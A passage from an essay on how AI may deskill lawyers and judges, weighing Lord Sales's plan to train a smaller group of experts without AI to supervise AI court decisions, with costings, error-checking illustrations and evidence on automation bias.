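In its article *Legal talent 2.0* (2026), the large City law firm Simmons & Simmons says early research, drafting and review were "part of the profession's training ground". Law firms have an interest in describing junior work this way because they charge clients for it. Still, Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with the claim, since the programmers who had to deal with their own errors learned most about finding them. Lord Sales's first premise is therefore plausible for tasks in which juniors make mistakes and somebody corrects them, but weak for other tasks.

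### AI as a teacher

AI could also provide some of the training that it takes away. A trainee could draft a note, ask AI to criticise it, and revise it repeatedly before a partner had time to read it. She could also practise arguing a case before a simulated judge, where her mistakes would not harm a client. Many trainees get little feedback from busy supervisors, so the fair comparison is between practice with AI and the training they actually receive.

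Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, told Bloomberg Law that recent models can answer questions better than most law professors can on the spot (*University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026). He saw some risk of deskilling if people use AI carelessly, but also a "tremendous opportunity" in simulations and other learning that many students could use at once.

The evidence for using AI to teach is promising but limited. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more when they used it as a tutor. In the Turkish schools, the version that gave hints mostly prevented harm, which is less than improving students' learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial closer to legal practice, in which 131 students prepared for a bar exam with an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor or a simulated scenario. All three groups used AI, so the trial can compare ways of teaching with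 AI but can't show whether they work better than ordinary study.

AI feedback on legal reasoning may also be wrong. In the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, AI graders agreed with each other but not with the human assessors. A trainee who practised with such a grader could learn to write answers that score well with it. Simulated cases are tidier than real ones unless somebody deliberately leaves out documents and makes clients change their story. AI is therefore likely to be a better substitute for the drafting exercises than for disclosure.

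### Junior work and junior hiring

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly. Sir Geoffrey Vos said in October 2025 that they had mostly been in denial about its value a year earlier and were now "piling into" it, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. In April 2026, the law firm Freshfields announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic to use AI across the firm, the Future Lawyer Blog reported. AI can also do junior work well. Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025) summarised an earlier randomised trial in which AI made law students considerably more productive in five of six legal tasks.

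Legal Cheek (2025), a news site for students and junior lawyers, concluded in December 2025 that the growth of solicitor apprenticeships for school leavers largely explained a fall in junior hiring by corporate law firms, and that AI did not yet seem to be a factor. The apprentices train at a firm for about six years instead of joining it after university, so a fall in the number of graduate trainees does not necessarily mean that fewer people are learning the work.

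Legal Cheek's conclusion is a year old and covers only corporate firms. Newer hiring figures would still be hard to interpret. Large firms usually recruit trainees about two years before they start, so most of those who started in 2026 received their offers when AI was much less capable. Since 2021, people have also been able to qualify through work experience in other roles, such as paralegal, and counts of traditional trainees don't include them. In January 2026, the government stopped funding most new solicitor apprentices aged 22 or over, which could reduce their number for reasons unrelated to AI.

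Junior barristers learn differently from junior solicitors, so figures for solicitors are of little use in studying them. A pupil barrister normally spends six months following a supervisor and another six taking some cases of her own. Barristers' chambers pay for pupillages largely out of their members' earnings, and the number they offer depends on how much work they have, including publicly funded work. Researchers could not infer the effect of AI from a change in that number unless they also allowed for changes in funding and demand.

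Headcounts are a poor test of Lord Sales's second premise, which is about what juniors do. A firm could hire as many trainees as before but have them spend their days approving AI drafts, or hire half as many and train them better. Firms record their lawyers' time in detail for billing, so they could compare the hours trainees spent on research, drafting and disclosure in 2022 and 2026. They could also ask partners to mark work that trainees from both years had done without AI.

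### Small claims as a training ground

Judges face both kinds of deskilling. Those already in office could lose skills. English judges normally practise as lawyers first, so if lawyers stop learning those skills, future judges could arrive without them. The second problem would take decades to appear after lawyers' training deteriorated, because most judges practise as lawyers for many years before they are appointed and can then stay in office until they are 75.

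The risk to sitting judges depends on which tasks AI takes over. Current guidance for judges warns against using AI for legal research, but the Ministry of Justice plans to test it for that purpose in the Crown Court, Scottish Legal News reported. A judge who writes out why the café owner owes £700 may also discover that her reasons do not support the figure. She may never notice the problem if AI writes a fluent explanation for her.

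Lord Sales's proposal could make the problem worse. Many new judges start as part-time deputy district judges and hear small claims, and many junior barristers argue their first civil cases at those hearings. If AI decided these claims on documents alone, new judges would have to start with harder cases, and new barristers would have fewer chances to make mistakes when little is at stake.

The court could keep some simple cases for new judges, but this would take judges' time. In the illustrative court where simple cases are quicker, keeping a tenth of them would use up about half of the spare time left by AI decisions.

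## Training a smaller group of experts to supervise AI

Lord Sales's answer to deskilling is to train some lawyers without AI so that they can later supervise it. Hilborne reported him as saying that parts of lawyers' education and later training may have to be "protected" from AI, so that they do their own research, analysis, drafting and reasoning. Law firms might choose a smaller group of lawyers and invest much more heavily in them, and the same might apply to judges. He admitted that this could be "economically uncomfortable", because the profession might need far fewer lawyers while spending more on some of them.

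Training without AI and training fewer people are separate ideas. A law school could make every student work without AI for a year, however many lawyers the profession needed. Evidence that beginners can learn less when AI does their work supports such a period, but not a smaller group. The argument for training fewer people depends on Lord Sales's expectation that AI will reduce the demand for lawyers.

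### Law schools, law firms and judges

Some universities already protect part of the law degree from AI. University College London assesses between 50% and 100% of each law module by methods that reliably exclude it, such as in-person exams and oral assessments, according to Legal Futures' *Law school sets minimum “secure” assessments to combat GenAI*. In the remaining coursework, students may not use AI to create or alter content unless the teacher in charge allows it for a good educational reason. The faculty's academics argue that although a student's legal brief may look like a law firm's, the skills she used to write it matter more than the document.

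The University of Chicago Law School restricts AI and personal devices mainly in the first year. It bans phones and laptops from core courses such as contracts and torts, with some exceptions, and holds exams in class without internet access. ABA Journal's *University of Chicago Law School restricts AI, bans personal devices for 1Ls* reported that teachers may encourage students in later years to experiment with AI in optional courses.

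An exam taken without AI can show whether students have learned to analyse a case, but it can't make them do the reading. In *AI and Legal Education*, Chesney (2026), dean of the University of Texas law school, pointed out that students have always had shortcuts such as study guides. He expects AI to tempt more students because it is private, always available and able to answer follow-up questions. He therefore asked his colleagues to question students at length in class, the only place where a teacher can be certain that they are thinking without AI.

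Students at the University of Law often spend an hour drafting a clause themselves and then see what AI produces, according to the Law Gazette. This exercise requires few resources, and comparing the two versions is good practice for supervising AI. The university is also one of four institutions that have agreed to use tools and teaching materials from Harvey, a legal AI company, in their courses, Legal Cheek reported. So a law school can evidently teach students to work with and without AI.

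Some American law firms have similar rules for new lawyers. At Barclay Damon, lawyers in their first three years must hand in their own draft or outline before using AI on a task. *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Bond, Schoeneck & King prohibits new lawyers from using AI tools. Harris (2026), in *Technology*, described a large US firm that has its own AI tools but bans junior lawyers from using AI so that senior lawyers can assess their abilities. The firm expects the junior lawyers to learn to use the tools later.

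Barclay Damon's rule seems better than a complete ban, because the junior lawyer makes her own mistakes and can then compare her draft with an AI version. But the firm adopted it only in 2026, so nobody can yet know whether it produces better lawyers. The evidence also does not justify a complete ban, since the law students in the Minnesota experiment did no worse after using AI for their first task. These rules are also hard to enforce. Another firm, Tully Rinckey, gives job applicants 24 hours to analyse a legal problem and asks them to certify that they did not use generative AI.

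An English firm could apply Barclay Damon's rule during the two years that a trainee solicitor traditionally spends moving between its departments. The trainee could write her first few drafts in each department without AI, since each one teaches a different area of law. Trainees must also pass the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE). *AI is everywhere—except in the SQE* (Ma, 2026) argues that the exam should cover AI skills because junior solicitors already use AI at work. Requiring candidates to pass without AI is useful for Lord Sales's purposes. The examiners could keep the existing papers and add one in which candidates look for errors in an AI draft.

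The Judicial College could provide the equivalent for judges. It trains about 24,000 people, including magistrates, tribunal members and coroners, and runs about 1,700 live courses a year (Judicial College, 2026). Judges who hear murder cases, serious sexual offences or public family law cases must take further training in those areas every three years (Judicial College prospectus, 2026). Judges who supervise AI decisions could have a similar obligation. In their training, they might decide ten closed cases without AI, compare their results with their colleagues', and then look for planted errors in ten AI decisions.

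The judiciary's current training on AI has other aims. *UK Judges Being Trained To Spot AI Threats In Courtrooms* (Faulkner, 2026) reports that judges are learning to recognise AI use in court and the threats it brings. *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* (Local Government Lawyer) notes that the Judicial College has also given them a guide to using Copilot Chat. A judge could complete both kinds of training and still lose the habit of working through a long file herself.

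### Vos's speech to law teachers

In August 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos said that practising lawyers had "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI (Neilson, 2026). However, he had told law teachers in April, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, that students would still need to learn the basics of subjects such as contract, tort and criminal law (Vos, 2026). They would also need to learn about data security, the ethics of new technology, and how to detect both AI fakes and false claims that genuine evidence is fake. He expected research to take up less of a lawyer's time, while analysis and strategy would remain.

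Vos recognised the problem that worries Lord Sales. He said it would be hard to teach analysis when AI did much of the underlying research, but he was "sure we will find ways around that problem". He did not suggest any, but Lord Sales's protected periods could be one. Their advice on AI is compatible if it applies at different stages. A student could learn contract law without AI in her first year and use AI heavily in her third, as Chicago intends.

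Vos and Lord Sales disagree more about how many lawyers there will be and what those lawyers will do. Vos thinks society will need lawyers "as much, if not more", whereas Lord Sales thinks the number may fall sharply. Vos's own account of the market partly supports Lord Sales's view. Vos said that clients now come to lawyers to confirm what AI has told them and expect to pay less, and that firms are recruiting fewer people as a result.

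Vos also expects lawyers to help people understand and accept decisions made by machines. Lord Sales wants a cadre of experts who can "interrogate and control" AI output. These jobs require different skills. A lawyer who clearly explains why an AI system refused a disability benefit might persuade the claimant to accept a wrong decision. To supervise the system, she would have to notice that the claimant was never asked how often he stops to rest.

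### Who pays for the training

Junior legal work has always served two purposes, billing and training, the law professor Nik Guggenberger told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). Clients who paid for a trainee to read 50 cases also paid for her education. If AI reads the cases and clients pay only for that, the firm has to pay for the trainee to read them too.

Suppose a firm spends £60,000 training a lawyer this way, which makes her worth £25,000 a year more to any employer. The firm pays her £10,000 of that in extra salary and keeps £15,000, so it recovers the cost in four years. But a rival that trains nobody could hire her after two years by raising the extra salary to £20,000. The rival would still gain £5,000 a year, while the firm that trained her would have lost £30,000. The training's total benefit exceeds its cost after about two and a half years, but a firm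 that expects to lose its trainees would not pay for it. If every firm reasons this way, there will be too few well-trained lawyers to hire.

Firms do train people, because many stay and a reputation for good training attracts applicants, so they will probably provide too little training rather than none. Firms could recover more of the cost by paying trainees less or making those who leave early repay it, but this would favour people with family money and could trap others in a bad job.

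A levy on the whole profession would remove the advantage firms gain by not training anyone. England and Wales have roughly 170,000 practising solicitors, who already pay annual fees to their regulator. An extra £100 from each would raise £17 million a year, enough to train about 280 people at £60,000 each. Small firms would object to paying for lawyers who go on to work in the City, so the fund would have to support trainees in every kind of practice.

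There is also a case for publicly funding this training. In Canadian Lawyer's *AI risks hollowing out the law firm apprenticeship model*, a new lawyer compares the law firm to a "teaching hospital", because Canada has no other institution that trains lawyers. Teaching hospitals in England receive public money to train doctors. The Ministry of Justice would save money if AI decided cases, and could spend some of the savings on training the people who supervise the system.

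Public money for training matters most in the subjects Lord Sales chose, such as disability benefits and small claims. Large commercial firms can best afford to train experts, but their lawyers seldom handle these cases. The lawyers who do often work for charities, councils and small legal aid firms, which have the least to spend. If the profession relied on commercial firms for training, the experts might be very good at checking AI contracts but know little about welfare law.

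AI companies could also pay for the training, and would probably like to, but lawyers might hesitate to criticise the products of a company that had paid for their training. The University College London academics warned universities about joining a business model designed to provide "a steady pipeline of future customers".

### How to choose the group

If firms chose the future experts when recruiting trainees, they would often be choosing among students of about 20, whose exam results are a poor guide to who will have professional judgment at 35. Lord Sales himself said that this judgment develops eventually, "if all goes well", after people have made bad points and learned why they were bad.

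Dame Victoria Sharp, whom Rozenberg quotes, listed the qualities a judge needs as "independence, integrity, legal ability, fairness, courtesy and courage". People who supervise AI need courage in particular, because they have to overrule a system that is usually right. They also need to know enough statistics to understand an error rate, and to have the patience to keep reading carefully after 50 correct decisions in a row. These qualities are not easy to identify in a job interview.

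A smaller intake would also make it harder to enter the profession. Guggenberger warned that entry would become very hard if firms consisted of partners and AI agents. A firm with ten places instead of 100 may rely more on well-known universities and on internships, which favour students who already have contacts. In May 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) announced a Judicial and Legal Diversity Board, co-chaired by the Lady Chief Justice. The board will find it difficult to widen the range of people who become judges if fewer people can become lawyers.

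The judiciary could also run short of candidates. Suppose 5,000 people enter the profession each year and 200 of them, or 4%, eventually become judges. If the intake fell to 1,000, 20% would have to become judges to fill the same posts. AI decisions might reduce the number of posts, but the remaining judges would have to handle the hardest cases, and law firms would compete for the same few experts.

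It would be safer to train many people first and choose the smaller group later. Every law student and trainee could have some protected time to work without AI, which costs little at university. Several years after they qualify, the profession could choose some of them for more intensive training. Examiners could mark their unaided work without knowing their names or employers, so that a lawyer at a housing charity would have the same chance as one at a City firm.

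### Checking 100,000 decisions

A small group could supervise AI only if it did not have to examine every case closely. As an illustration, suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 3,000 wrong. Suppose also that a judge works 1,500 hours a year, takes 30 minutes to check a decision, and notices 70% of the errors in the decisions she checks.

| What judges check | Judges needed | Errors they see | Errors they correct |
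|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 33 | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| A random 5% | 1.7 | 150 | 105 |
| The 5% that seem most likely to be wrong | 1.7 | 1,200 | 840 |

Spending 30 minutes checking each of 100,000 decisions would take 50,000 hours. This could still save time, since deciding the same cases at two hours each would occupy 133 judges. But 30 minutes may not be enough to check a decision properly. In Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti asks whether a lawyer must reconstruct an AI system's whole analysis in order to verify it. Doing so would remove much of the time saved, but it is unclear what a lawyer's approval is worth without it.

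Checking a random 5% of cases takes only 2,500 hours but leaves 2,895 errors uncorrected. A tenant whose case the system decided wrongly would have a 3.5% chance of a judge noticing and correcting the error. Her main protection would be her right to a human rehearing. The last row of the table assumes that software can pick out a group of cases containing 40% of the errors. Checking those cases would help many more people in the same number of hours, but it would miss errors in cases that looked ordinary.

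The court would still need random checks to measure how often the system goes wrong, but it would have to allow for the judges' own mistakes. In this example, the judges would find 105 errors in 5,000 decisions and report an error rate of 2.1%, when the true rate was 3%. To correct for this, the court could mix in decisions with known errors, much as airports insert images of weapons to test the staff who screen baggage. If the judges noticed 70% of the planted errors, the court could divide 2.1% by 0.7 to get the true rate.

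### Automation bias among experts

The 70% catch rate may be optimistic. If 33 judges checked every decision, each would read about 3,000 a year, of which only about 90 would be wrong. Scopelliti argues that the greatest risk may come from trusting AI because it is usually right. He calls this the "human rubber-stamp problem", in which a signature shows who approved the work but not who did the reasoning. The managing partners at Alexander's event also considered lawyers trusting AI too much one of their biggest challenges.

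The evidence on how well experts resist automation bias comes mainly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

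These results support Lord Sales's view that a supervisor needs expertise, but they also suggest that expertise is not enough. If the judges in the example noticed only 45% of errors, checking every decision would correct 1,350 of the 3,000 errors instead of 2,100. A radiologist classifying a scan does a different job from a judge reading a file, and some of the scans may have been hard to classify even without a misleading suggestion. But the radiologists saw many wrong suggestions, and a judge who sees a wrong decision only three times in a hundred may be even less alert than they were.

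Teaching people about AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. For some, the language model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

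The way the court organises the checking may therefore matter as much as whom it trains. A judge could decide each case before seeing the AI decision, and a colleague could review the case if the two decisions differed. If this took an hour per case, checking a random 5% would need 3.3 judges instead of 1.7, which the court could afford in order to measure the error rate. Checking all 100,000 decisions this way would need 67 judges, and the court would have little use for the AI decisions because a judge would already have decided every case.

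### Susskind's objection

Professor Richard Susskind's argument, if correct, would remove much of the need to train experts to supervise AI. Rose reported in September 2026 that Susskind thinks people who say a machine can never exercise judgement are confusing a process with its outcome. He argues that judgement is how humans deal with uncertainty, so what matters is whether machines can deal with it too. He thinks they clearly can, by drawing on far more data than any lawyer's experience provides. He predicts that by the early 2030s most legal AI systems will not need human supervision, and that having a human in the loop "will more likely diminish than improve performance".

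A supervisor can make results worse. In the example, judges who check every decision correct 2,100 errors. But they also see 97,000 correct decisions, and if they wrongly overturn 2.2% of those, they create about as many errors as they remove. If the AI system improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the judges do more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about 0.7% of the correct ones. Supervisors therefore have to become more accurate as the system does. The earlier trial, in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who were using it, suggests that experts do not automatically improve on a good system.

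Susskind's argument is much weaker against random checks. Somebody has to know which results were right to discover that human supervisors make them worse. Airport records may settle a dispute over a flight delay, but the standard for whether someone had a good reason for claiming a benefit late comes from what judges have decided in similar cases. The courts would still need some people who could answer that question without AI, though perhaps only enough to check a sample. Susskind also accepts that society may regard human involvement in criminal law as important in itself.

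Students who start a law degree in 2027 would normally qualify in about 2032 and would be unlikely to become judges before the 2040s. Susskind expects most AI systems to need no supervision by about 2032. If he is right, some of the money spent on training these students to supervise AI under Lord Sales's plan will have been wasted. If he is wrong and they have not been trained, the courts could not quickly train others, so a modest programme is reasonable insurance.

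Training a smaller group of experts would not help the courts until those experts were ready. The people who would supervise AI decisions in the early 2030s are already lawyers and judges, most of whom learned their work before language models existed. For them, regular practice without AI is more urgent than a new system for selecting trainees, and the Judicial College could add this practice to judges' compulsory courses.
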